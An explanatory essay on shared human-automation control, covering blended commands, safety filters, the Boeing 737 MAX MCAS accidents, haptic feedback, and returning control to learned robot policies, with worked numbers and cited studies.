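The weight α runs from 0, which gives the person full control, to 1, which gives it to the automation. Suppose the operator pushes the cup towards the sink at 0.10 metres per second, while the automation is still trying to reach the shelf and commands 0.06 metres per second in the opposite direction. With α at 0.5, the arm moves at

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × (−0.06) = +0.02 metres per second

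The arm moves towards the sink, but at a fifth of the speed the operator asked for. If α were 0.625, the arm would stop, and above that it would carry the cup back to the shelf against the operator's push.

An operator who doesn't know about the blending will probably push harder. Doubling the command to 0.20 raises the arm's speed from 0.02 to 0.07, so the arm seems sluggish at first and then too sensitive. To get the intended 0.10, the operator has to command 0.26. If the automation then stops targeting the shelf and α drops to zero, the arm speeds up to 0.26 although the operator's hand has not moved.

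### When the robot guesses the wrong goal

Designers usually let α vary. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) describe a robot that first predicts what the person is trying to do, then decides how strongly to help. They argue that the strength of the help should depend on the robot's confidence and on the person.

An earlier experiment used a simple measure of confidence. In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012), the robot's confidence was

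c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the person's distance from the predicted target and D is a constant. If D is 50 cm, confidence is 0.2 at a distance of 40 cm and 0.8 at 10 cm. A robot that measured d from its own gripper would have a further problem, because its help would bring the gripper closer to the target and so raise its confidence, even if the target was wrong.

Eight students steered a robot called HERB with their arm movements and tried to grasp the farther of two objects. In some tasks the robot helped them towards that object, and in others it headed for whichever object was closer, which at first was the wrong one. With "timid" help, the robot's share of control, α, rose with its confidence but never reached full control, whereas with "aggressive" help the robot took over completely once its confidence passed a threshold.

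Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and those with a wrong prediction took 30 seconds longer than those with a correct one. When the task was hard and the prediction correct, every participant was faster with aggressive help and preferred it. When the prediction was wrong, timid help was faster and participants clearly preferred it. After seeing the robot make a mistake, they no longer trusted the aggressive mode and couldn't tell from the robot's movement whether its prediction was right this time. The sample of eight people was very small, but predicting the wrong goal had a large effect.

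More elaborate estimates of confidence can fail too. Suppose the robot's model includes only two goals, the shelf and the sink, and the operator wants to hand the cup to somebody standing near the sink. The robot might give the sink a probability of 95% because the probabilities have to add up to 100% and the shelf fits even worse. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) proposes estimating how well the operator's movements fit the most likely goal, and having the robot help less when they fit badly.

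Some designers cap α instead. The system in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps it at 0.8 so that the person always has some control. That may not be enough to override the machine. With α at 0.8, the operator pushing towards the sink at 0.10 metres per second would see the arm move towards the shelf at 0.028, and would have to command more than 0.24 to move it towards the sink.

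### Limits on the operator's commands

A safety filter leaves a command alone unless it would break a limit, and then makes the smallest change that respects the limit. Suppose the gripper is x metres from a wall and moves at speed v, which is negative towards the wall. The filter might require

v ≥ −γ × x

where γ sets how quickly the gripper may close the gap. With x at 0.2 metres and γ at 1 per second, the gripper may approach at up to 0.2 metres per second. If the operator commands −0.5, the filter changes this to −0.2, the nearest speed it allows. It doesn't change a command of −0.1 or any movement away from the wall.

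The limit tightens as the gripper gets closer. If the operator keeps pushing, the distance shrinks to 0.2 × e^(−γt) metres after t seconds. With γ at 1 per second, that is 7.4 cm after one second, 2.7 cm after two and 1.0 cm after three. The gripper never quite reaches the wall, which is useful when the operator hasn't seen it but a nuisance when they want to place something against it.

The operator might take the slow movement for a delay in the connection, a heavy load or a faulty motor, particularly if the camera doesn't show the wall. They could work out the cause by pushing harder and then reversing:

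| Cause of the slow movement | What happens if the operator pushes harder | What happens if the operator reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Arm speeds up late | Arm reverses late |
| Heavy load | Arm speeds up a little, until the motor reaches its limit | Arm is slow in this direction too |
| Blending towards another goal | Arm speeds up | Arm moves much faster than before |
| Safety filter | Nothing changes | Arm moves at the full commanded speed |

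With a cup in the gripper, operators are more likely to keep pushing than to run such a test. If an operator pushes until the command reaches −1.0 and then steers the gripper past the end of the wall, the limit disappears and the arm's speed jumps from 0.2 metres per second or less to 1.0.

The filter in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a neural network to predict whether a movement will lead to a spill. When an operator gripped an open bag of sweets by the base and pulled up sharply, the filter overrode the pull. When the operator moved the bag from side to side, the filter only slowed the movement. Unlike a wall, this limit wouldn't be visible in any camera view, so the operator has to guess where it lies.

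The timing of a filter also affects how it feels. For *Safety with Agency* (2025), Oh, Lidard and colleagues had 83 people race a car around the Silverstone circuit in a driving simulator. One group drove with a last-resort filter, which waited until a crash was barely avoidable and then replaced the driver's input. Another had a filter that stepped in earlier but changed the steering, throttle and brake as little as possible. A third group had no help. The researchers told everyone that they might get help from an AI.

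The smoother filter was active for 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but it changed the controls by about 40% less on average. Drivers who used it had significantly fewer failures than drivers with no help. They also felt significantly more in control than drivers with the last-resort filter, and not significantly less in control than drivers with no help. People therefore seem to mind large corrections more than frequent ones.

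Filters can also correct unsafe blends. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out that a blend of two safe commands can be unsafe, as in the vase example. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) therefore put the filter after the blend in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*. Ten people in virtual reality used a robot arm to drop three cubes into a basket among obstacles. Blending without the filter tended to cause more collisions than no blending, and adding the filter reduced them. Collisions were fewest with the filter and no blending.

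Participants mostly preferred either no help or blending with the filter. The sample was too small to show significant differences in their ratings.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. In both, software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots were flying by hand. The aircraft's movement therefore depended on both the pilot's commands and the software's. The effect was similar to averaging the two or limiting the pilot's commands, though MCAS did neither.

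Pilots raise and lower the nose with the control column. They can also tilt the horizontal stabilizer, a small wing at the tail, so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the column. This is called trimming, and they do it with a thumb switch or a hand-operated wheel. The autopilot, the speed trim system and MCAS could also trim the aircraft automatically. Barshi, Degani and colleagues write in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like the previous generation of the 737. If it worked as intended, pilots would have had little reason to notice it.

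If the autopilot trimmed the nose down by mistake, a pilot could stop it by pulling the column back, which triggered a switch under the floor. But MCAS was designed to act while the pilot was pulling back, so the switch did not work when MCAS was active. Pilots might not know which program was trimming the aircraft, and therefore whether pulling back would stop it. Degani's cruise control had the same fault. Barshi and colleagues point out that the aircraft's system could be completely predictable to its designers and still look random to a pilot.

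The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed, and the cues in the cockpit suggested other problems. A sensor on the left side was misreading the angle at which the wing met the air. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began shaking to warn of a stall, and it kept shaking. Alerts then indicated that the left and right instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The captain reasonably asked for the unreliable-airspeed checklist.

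The crew then retracted the flaps, a normal step after takeoff, which armed MCAS. When the nose went down, the captain ordered the flaps partly extended again, and this stopped MCAS. The flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out, but somebody raised them again. The crew did not discuss raising them in the transcript, so they had probably not connected the flaps with the problem.

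The captain countered each of 21 MCAS activations with the thumb switch and kept the aircraft flying. He never mentioned the struggle, and the first officer may not have known about it. Barshi and colleagues suggest that even the captain may not have been fully aware of the forward pressure on the column, because the stall warning was shaking his hands.

The captain then asked the first officer to fly. The aircraft was correctly trimmed at that moment, so its movement did not show how much work the captain had been doing. MCAS activated again, the first officer did not use the thumb switch enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea. Even after a perfect exchange of control, the first officer would not have known about MCAS.

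The Ethiopian crew supposedly knew about MCAS and had reviewed the procedure for disabling it. Their crash suggests that, as in Tempe, general knowledge of the software is not enough. Barshi and colleagues propose a prominent mode indication, an alert or better training.

### How much help people notice

Robot operators can often feel that something is helping them. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people use a joystick to move a robot arm to a can. The software blended only the direction of movement and left the speed to the joystick, so the arm would not have crawled as in the cup example. Participants made pairs of attempts with different values of α and said which had involved more help. When α differed by 0.1, most thought the two were equal. When it differed by 0.2, more people answered correctly than not.

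The participants knew about the help and were trying to detect it. Operators who are concentrating on a task, or who don't know about the help, may well miss larger differences.

As α rose, people felt less in control and the arm took a shorter path. Across 120 attempts, sense of control and path length had a correlation of 0.52. The trade-off is not strict, since some people at high values of α still had a nearly direct path and a sense of control above the neutral point.

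Collier and colleagues then gave participants a dial for setting α themselves. The average setting was around 0.5 in 54% of 192 attempts, around 1 in 20% and 0 in 5%. But the dial started at 0.5, and participants left it alone in two thirds of attempts, so the settings may reflect the default more than participants' preferences.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes a robot that starts helping before it has identified the user's goal, by choosing movements that are useful on average across the possible goals. People finished faster and with less input than with a robot that predicted one goal and then blended its commands with theirs. Their ratings were still mixed, because some cared more about control than speed.

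People also change their behaviour when they notice help. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024), 24 people played a video game in which they steered a spiked ball into bubbles. With α at 0.5, many aimed at a group of bubbles and left the fine steering to the software. With α at 1, their keys only affected the software's estimate of which bubble they wanted. They popped the most bubbles this way, but one wrote, "I realized that I was not in control," and ten described pressing keys at random, compared with one under direct control.

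Random key presses are a problem for software that treats every input as evidence of a goal. The small test movements that some participants in a second experiment made to learn how the robot responded cause the same problem. Trying harder to find out what the automation is doing may therefore make its estimate of the person's goal less accurate.

In that second experiment, 30 people used a robot arm to grasp a cup of sweets while the software pulled the arm towards three false goals. With α at 0.5, they succeeded in 35% of their first 120 attempts. The 16 people who had done worst then tried with α at 0.2 and succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. The arm also moved at half speed and they had some practice by then, so the lower α explains only part of the improvement. People can evidently learn to work against help that is consistently wrong, but an operator who takes over for ten seconds has no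 time to do so.

### Feeling the automation through the controls

Motorised controls can let an operator feel the automation's influence. Suppose a joystick pushes back with 10 newtons for every metre per second that the filter removes. If the filter reduces a command of −0.5 m/s to −0.2 m/s near the wall, the joystick pushes back with 3 newtons. If the operator pushes harder, to −1.0 m/s, and the filter still allows only −0.2 m/s, the force rises to 8 newtons, so the operator at least feels a response to the extra push.

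*Multimodal Shared Autonomy for Social Navigation Assistance of Telepresence Robots* (2022) reviews studies in which such forces worked well for immediate corrections, because people react to them by reflex. But a force doesn't show why it was applied. If the joystick also pushes back when the robot's arm touches something, the operator can't tell whether a push comes from a filter or a real obstacle. The review describes one study in which people accepted the help more readily when a visual display accompanied the force.

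*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) compared no help, ordinary shared control, and shared control that also conveyed the robot's intention. It found that conveying the intention improved agreement between the person and the robot. Seven participants preferred a device with force feedback, and five preferred an ordinary joystick, which they found simpler and more familiar.

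Forces can also mask each other, as they may have for the Lion Air captain. A designer who uses vibration for warnings and steady pressure for corrections has to check that an operator can still feel the pressure while the control is vibrating.

### Learned policies as assistants

A learned policy can stay partly in control while a person corrects it. This seems risky, because people usually step in when the policy is going wrong. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore reduced the policy's share of control, α, when the person's command pointed in a different direction from the policy's, when the scene was unlike the training data, and when the person pushed hard.

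In their formula, a gentle push at 20% of full strength, in exactly the policy's direction and in a familiar scene, gives an α of about 0.91. A push at 80% in the same direction reduces it to about 0.002. Even a gentle push in the opposite direction makes α practically zero. The software changes α over several steps, so the operator doesn't get control instantly. In a simulated coffee-making task, the robot typically took 0.20 seconds to come close to the person's command, compared with 1.15 seconds when α stayed at 0.5 and 0.15 seconds with no blending.

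This design makes use of the natural reaction to a sluggish arm, because an operator who pushes harder really does get more control.

Fourteen people with little robotics experience tried the method on a real arm, either putting a can in a cupboard or scooping almonds. They finished successful attempts sooner and spent less time correcting the robot than when they took over completely. During corrections, the policy kept 57% of the control on average. Participants' ratings of workload and helpfulness did not clearly differ between the methods. The changes of control were 57% smoother by the researchers' measure, but participants did not rate them as smoother. The researchers did not ask participants whether they had noticed how much control the policy kept.

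A company may want to keep blending even if its operators don't care about it. Policies trained on the blended movements from experts' corrections put the can away in 70% of attempts, compared with 40% for policies trained on experts' ordinary corrections.

Another approach is to give the person and the policy different jobs. *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for pavement delivery robots in which a vision-language-action model does all the steering. The operator guides the model by typing an instruction such as "slow down", drawing a path on the video or giving an arrow for speed and direction. This is much like advising a robotaxi remotely, except that giving an arrow is much closer to driving.

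In a test on recorded video, giving instructions instead of steering reduced the number of frames under human control by 44%. No real operators took part. Software decided when a takeover was necessary, and each one lasted two seconds. The researchers also ran a robot over 2.8 km of real pavement routes, where people had to operate it 1.73% of the time, compared with 9.74% for the best of three other systems.

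Neither test measured whether operators understood what the robot would do with an instruction. An instruction stays in force for a limited time, so the robot could still be following an arrow that suited the pavement a few seconds ago but no longer does. If the robot leaves a path the operator drew, the operator has to decide whether it misread the drawing or is avoiding something. AURA has an advantage over blending here because its interface draws the predicted path on the video, so the operator can compare it with their instruction.

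### Hiding the help, showing it or switching it off

The data support helping operators more than they support hiding that help. The argument for hiding it is that it can prevent collisions and save effort without demanding the operator's attention. The racing drivers had far fewer failures with the smoother filter, but arrows on the screen showed them every change it made. Help may also be hard to hide once it is strong enough to matter, since many people in the study by Collier and colleagues noticed a change in α of 0.2.

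An operator could take much longer to notice a filter that rarely acts. They would then first notice it close to an obstacle, when a wrong guess about why the arm is slow could do the most harm.

None of these studies compared the same help with and without an explanation of what it was doing. The nearest evidence, from robots that convey their intentions and from displays that accompany force feedback, favours showing people what the help is doing. Guler and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people agreed more with help they could understand and were more satisfied with it. But Oh and colleagues warn that their arrows may change how people drive and that drivers may come to rely on the filter. People could also stop looking at an arrow that appears for 30% of a drive.

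A display could stay hidden until the machine departs noticeably from the operator's command. Collier and colleagues suggest measuring the angle between the commanded and actual directions, which was larger when people felt less in control. That measure would miss the cup that moves slowly towards the sink and the gripper that slows near the wall, because each moves in the commanded direction. The display would also need to compare the commanded and actual speeds and show the cause of any difference, for example "slowed: wall 20 cm from gripper".

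Operators also need a way to switch the help off. For blending, a firm push is a good override, and the results from Smith and colleagues suggest that it takes very little time. It would be a bad override for a safety filter, because operators push hardest when they haven't seen the obstacle. A filter still needs an override, because a faulty sensor can make it block a movement that is safe and necessary, but the override should be a separate control that nobody will operate by reflex. The 737 MAX crashes suggest that the override should also work the same way whichever program is acting.

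## Returning control to the automation

After correcting a problem, the operator usually gives control back to the automation, which can then surprise them again. The operator knows what they changed and why, but the automation may still hold targets from before the takeover or handle the new situation badly.

### A stored speed of 65 mph

Suppose a driver sets cruise control to 65 mph on a motorway, brakes for an exit and turns onto a road with a 35 mph limit. Braking switches cruise control off, but the car still stores the 65 mph setting. The driver presses "resume", expecting the car to hold its present speed, but it accelerates. At 2 m/s², it reaches 44 mph after two seconds and 65 mph after less than seven, about 150 metres down the road.

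This driver is right about the mode, since they know that cruise control was off and that the button switches it on, but they have forgotten the target speed.

Carmakers mostly leave it to the driver to remember the set speed. Land Rover advises drivers to use the resume button only if they are aware of the set speed and intend to return to it. A manual published by Mopar, a service brand for Ram and other makes, warns that resuming a speed that is too high for the traffic could make the car accelerate too sharply. With ordinary cruise control, the button works at any speed above 20 mph, so it would work on the 35 mph road. Few drivers would guess that in the Land Rover, how hard the car accelerates also depends on the following distance they last chose, with a shorter distance giving stronger acceleration.

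Adaptive cruise control returns to the set speed when the road ahead clears, without the driver pressing a button. An owner's manual hosted by ManualsOnline warns that the system may lose track of the vehicle ahead on an exit ramp and accelerate to the set speed, which could startle drivers and make them lose control.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, requires that when the car detects a new speed limit below its current maximum, the maximum must drop to that limit. The stored 65 would become 35, and pressing "resume" would do no harm. But the regulation requires only that the system "aim to" determine the limit, so a car that misses the sign may keep 65 as its maximum. The rule also doesn't help a driver who was doing 20 mph because the road was icy.

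Under the same regulation, how speed control returns depends on how the driver overrode it. If the driver brakes harder than the system, speed control must stay off until the driver takes a separate action. If the driver overrides it with the accelerator, it resumes by itself.

The automation can also resume steering by itself, as General Motors' Super Cruise does. GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features* explains that a light bar on the wheel pulses blue while the driver steers, and that the driver should keep the car centred in its lane until the bar turns green. A driver who centres the car for some other reason could therefore return steering to the system without meaning to, and would have to notice the light's colour to realise it.

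### Drivers who do not let go

Researchers have studied hand-back in cars much less than takeover. In *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, Wintersberger, Green and Riener noted this gap and suggested that hand-back seems less complex.

Returning control to the automation can also confuse people. *Haptic Feedback for the Transfer of Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (Di Campli San Vito, Brown and colleagues, 2020) reports pilot tests in which drivers switched the automation on but kept hold of the wheel or kept a foot on the accelerator. The researchers thought the drivers were unsure when the car had fully taken over. In a car that lets the accelerator override the speed control, a foot left on the pedal could also interfere with the return of control.

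The researchers then had 14 Jaguar Land Rover employees hand control to the automation in a simulator by pulling both gear paddles for two seconds. Each driver tried three kinds of feedback. One was a progress bar on a screen. In another, the paddles cooled from 32 to 26°C during the transfer, then the paddles and accelerator vibrated when it was complete. The third combined the two. In every version, a voice also announced that the automation was on.

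The kind of feedback did not significantly affect how quickly drivers let go of the wheel and pedal. With the combined feedback, drivers kept closer to the middle of the lane during the hand-back than just before it, but lane-keeping did not differ significantly between the three versions, so the evidence for the vibrating paddles is weak. Many of the drivers had used similar automation before and may have needed little feedback.

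*Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020) found that people who had taken an introductory tour handed back control faster, but only the first time. The researchers had told them to press a button as soon as the car announced that the automation was ready, so the result shows how fast people follow a prompt, not whether they can judge when to hand back control. Someone who takes longer might be safer if, for example, the automation has a stored speed of 65 mph and the car is on a 35 mph road.

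### What the robot inherits

A robot can hold an outdated target just as a car can, but returning control to a learned policy can go wrong in more ways. Suppose the operator has taken over the arm with the cup and now gives back control.

| Problem at the hand-back | Example | What the arm may do |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated subtask | The software still holds "put cup on shelf" after the operator has moved the cup to the sink | Carry the cup back to the shelf |
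| Operator's movements in the observation history | The last second of recorded positions shows the arm moving left | Keep moving left |
| Unfamiliar pose | The operator has left the elbow higher than it ever was in the training data | Move erratically or get stuck |
| Object moved by hand | Somebody in the room has taken the cup out of the gripper | Go through the motions of placing a cup |
| Unchanged policy | The operator has lifted the cup away from the shelf and changed nothing else | Fail in the same place again |

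A policy that uses only the latest images avoids some of these problems because it has no history that could cause errors. But it may be unable to detect whether it has already done a step that leaves no visible trace, such as adding the first of two scoops of coffee. Policies that use recent movement can depend on it heavily, as Cercola and colleagues found with a driving model's speed. If a person drove slowly past an obstacle and then returned control, such a model might keep driving slowly.

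### Success after an intervention

Most tests of robot policies start from a tidy scene, so they reveal little about how a robot will perform when somebody returns control halfway through a task. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested policies in simulation from the middle of attempts that had gone wrong. The robot might have lost its grip, for example, or be heading for the wrong object. The researchers replayed the recorded actions up to that moment and then let a policy continue with the original instruction.

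Every policy did worse from the middle of a task than from a normal start. On one set of tasks, UnifoLM's success rate fell from 98.8% to 48.0%. π0.5, the best policy, fell from 94.2% to 64.4%. These figures probably underestimate success after an ordinary hand-back, because an operator would usually fix the problem before returning control. The researchers had also kept only situations in which four reference policies succeeded in 10 to 90% of attempts, to exclude those that were too easy or too hard.

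Policies were especially bad at recovering from their own mistakes. On a second set of tasks, they succeeded in 15 to 20% of attempts from situations they had created. The best other policy for each group of situations succeeded in 58 to 70%, so most of the situations were recoverable. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose the best alternative after seeing the results and took the situations from attempts in which the original policy had failed. Even so, an operator who returns control to a robot without changing anything should expect it to fail again.

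Li, Zhao and colleagues also tested something close to a takeover and hand-back. A separate controller, trained on the successes of other policies, steered the robot for 30 steps and then returned control to the unchanged π0.5. Over 200 situations with five attempts each, the robot succeeded in 71.2% of attempts, compared with 64.4% without the correction, so the intervention prevented about a fifth of the failures. A person might do better, because this controller always handed back control after 30 steps, whether or not it had fixed the problem.

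Going back 30 steps and letting π0.5 try again worked slightly better, with a success rate of 74.0%. But the simulation put the objects back as well as the robot, which a real robot can't do. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a system that rewinds real robots out of bad situations before an operator corrects them. In one example, a mug misses its holder and falls onto the table on its side, where even a person steering the robot has difficulty with it. Rewinding helps most if it starts before the mug falls, since afterwards it would move only the arm.

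Recovery also depends on the stage of the task. When the robot was in the wrong position relative to an object, the LingBot-VA policy recovered in 86% of attempts if the robot was still approaching the object, but in only 22% if it was already placing the object. An operator working with that policy might do better to put the object down and let the robot pick it up again than to hand back control in mid-air. Another policy, Fast-WAM, recovered in 65% of the same placing situations, so operators would need to learn separately for each policy when to hand back control.

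The tests did not measure how long a robot ran after the hand-back before its next failure. A company would need this figure to decide how long operators should keep watching. If most repeated failures came within ten seconds, an operator who watched for that long would catch most of them, but if they typically came after three minutes, the operator might already be helping another robot.

### Checks before release

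The software can show the operator the robot's next action before it moves, for example by drawing the gripper's planned path over the video. If the path leads back to the shelf, the operator can keep control. If the operator hands over control, the robot must execute the same action chunk it displayed, because a new sample from the policy could go the other way. The preview covers only that chunk, so if it is one second of movement and the shelf and the sink are in roughly the same direction, both plans will look alike.

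Software can also compare the robot's current state with the training data. Suppose the elbow angle averaged 50 degrees in training, with a standard deviation of 10. An angle of 80 degrees is three standard deviations above the average, and the software could refuse the hand-back until the operator reduces it. Moletta and colleagues note that diffusion policies generally lack such an explicit check and rely on the demonstrations to cover whatever situations arise.

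Checking each joint separately would miss unfamiliar combinations of joint angles. An elbow at 60 degrees and a wrist at 40 may both be common, even though no demonstration had them together. A familiar state can also be unsafe, because the policy may have failed in a familiar position above the shelf.

A monitor trained on failures can catch some of these cases. Li, Zhao and colleagues trained a vision-language model to recognise from the images when an attempt had gone off course. Using this monitor to time the start of the 30-step correction raised the success rate from 71.2% to 75.5%. But the monitor stopped running after its first alarm, so it could not warn of a second failure after the hand-back.

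Re-planning from scratch means discarding the stored subtask, remaining actions and observation history, and computing a new plan from the current images. This removes the outdated targets, but it may also discard information the software needs, such as the fact that one scoop of coffee is already in the cup. If the operator's original instruction was to put the cup on the shelf, the new plan will still put it there unless the operator changes the instruction. Re-planning also doesn't fix a policy that makes the same mistake whenever it is given the same scene.

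Starting the robot slowly gives the operator more time to react. If the operator takes a second to respond, an arm moving at its normal 20 cm per second travels 20 cm in that time, but only 5 cm at a quarter of that speed. A slow start helps when the arm sets off in the wrong direction, but does little when the gripper lets go of the cup. It can also spoil tasks that depend on speed, such as tossing an object into a bin, and the robot may have returned to full speed by the time it reaches the place where it failed before.

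All of these checks miss some failures, so the operator should keep a hand on the controls for a while after returning control. However, the operator can't stop a failure that happens faster than a person can react, and people find it hard to keep watching a robot when nothing happens. Watching also takes time that a company may want the operator to spend on other robots. A reasonable compromise would be to watch until the robot has passed the point where it failed before, instead of for a fixed number of seconds.

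### Robots that learn from corrections

If operators keep correcting the same mistake, a company can add their corrections to the training data. In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 20 hours of demonstrations of three two-handed tasks, including unscrewing an assembly with an electric drill. They then trained it further with either one more hour of ordinary demonstrations or one hour of data from runs in which people had corrected the policy. Scores were 19% higher on average with the correction data.

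The researchers tested each policy only ten times per task, but there is good reason to expect such a result. A skilled person rarely gets into trouble in an ordinary demonstration, whereas corrections start from situations caused by the policy's own mistakes and show how to get out of them.

*OopsieRecover* (2026) describes a method for learning from a few corrections. A vision-language model proposes explanations for a correction, such as "don't tilt the mug while placing it". The software checks each explanation against all the other corrections and keeps the explanations that are neither too narrow nor too permissive. With five to eight corrections per task, real robots got 61.0% of the way through their tasks on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The improvement carried over to new positions, objects and scenes.

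This is useful, but a correction made with one mug could change how the robot handles a jar in another room. The operator who made the correction may not expect that, and the operator in the other room may not know about the correction. The explanation could also be wrong if, for example, the operator kept the mug level only because it was full.

*BEE* (2026) also treats corrections as evidence of what people want rather than as movements to copy. Its model predicts how a person would correct a proposed action and how much such corrections vary in each direction. The policy then learns by trial and error, under a constraint whose strength in each direction is proportional to

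1 ÷ (variance of the corrections)

If people's corrections when inserting a plug vary by 1 mm sideways and 5 mm in height, the constraint is 25 times as strong sideways as vertically. The method averaged a 91.2% success rate across three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement learning methods. It also needed the fewest interventions on the real tasks. But where people's corrections varied a lot, the policy has more freedom to develop movements that no operator showed it.

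Some human corrections are not worth learning from. *ROVE* (2026) treats human corrections to humanoid robots as mixed in quality because these robots are hard to steer. Li, Huang and colleagues also warn that corrections can contain poor recoveries and panicked movements.

Companies also have to make sure retraining doesn't erase skills the robot already had. In *MoE-DAgger* (2026), people supplied only about two minutes of corrections for each of two pushing tasks. The researchers always combined these corrections with the original data when retraining the policies.

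The way researchers collect corrections may leave out the hand-back itself. In *RaC* (2025), the operator steers the robot back to a familiar situation and demonstrates the correct next step, and then the attempt ends. The researchers stop there because everything afterwards would depend partly on the person and so differ from what the policy meets when it works alone. That makes sense if the aim is a robot that needs no help. But a robot in somebody's home has to carry on after each correction, and training data collected this way would include little of what happens next.

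Training a robot to correct an old failure can make an operator's experience with it misleading. Suppose operators have learned to take over whenever a robot arm reaches for the left end of the shelf, where it used to drop cups. After training on their corrections, the arm backs away when the cup is badly placed and tries again, as the operators did. An operator who has never seen it do this may think it is failing and interrupt the recovery.

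Operators also get less practice as failures become rarer, and the remaining failures are likely to be kinds that nobody has corrected yet. Companies could prepare operators by showing them recordings of the robot's old and new versions in the same situations, especially where both succeed but the new one takes a different path.

### Control that returns without a request

Some automated systems take back control without being asked. On the Boeing 737 MAX, pilots could stop MCAS from pushing the nose down by using their trim switches. But according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS would act again after five seconds if the sensor still showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The switches corrected the aircraft's trim but not the faulty sensor reading, so MCAS pushed the nose down again.

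On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same problem in the same aircraft. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor, then switched it on again, in effect handing control of the trim back to the automation. The problem came back almost immediately, so he disconnected the motor again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently used the cutout switches too, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the control column. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs from the pilots about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the crew had restored power to the trim system. Five seconds later, the automatic system pushed the nose down. The recorder doesn't show why the crew restored the power. If they wanted their own electric trim back, they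 couldn't get it without also reconnecting MCAS, because the same switches disconnected both.

A robot with a timeout could surprise its operator in a similar way. Suppose the operator holds the cup still above the sink while somebody moves a plate. After five seconds without input, the robot resumes its old task and carries the cup to the shelf. A still joystick may mean that the operator has left, is thinking, or wants the arm to stay where it is, and the software can't distinguish these cases. A lost connection can also restart the automation, and then the robot can't warn the operator.

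Sometimes the automation has a good reason to take control without being asked. Wintersberger and colleagues give the example of a driver having a stroke or a seizure. They also list drivers who are drunk, exhausted or aggressive, and doubt that these drivers would accept the takeover. They argue that the car must then explain why it has overruled them, or try to calm them if they react badly.

In less urgent cases, a pause is usually safer than a restart. Under UN Regulation 171, if emergency braking has brought a car to a standstill, its assistance system may not start driving again without input from the driver. A robot arm could likewise hold still when its timer runs out, sound an alert, and wait for somebody to release it. On a two-legged robot, the software would have to keep control of balance throughout, but it could keep the cup where the operator was holding it.
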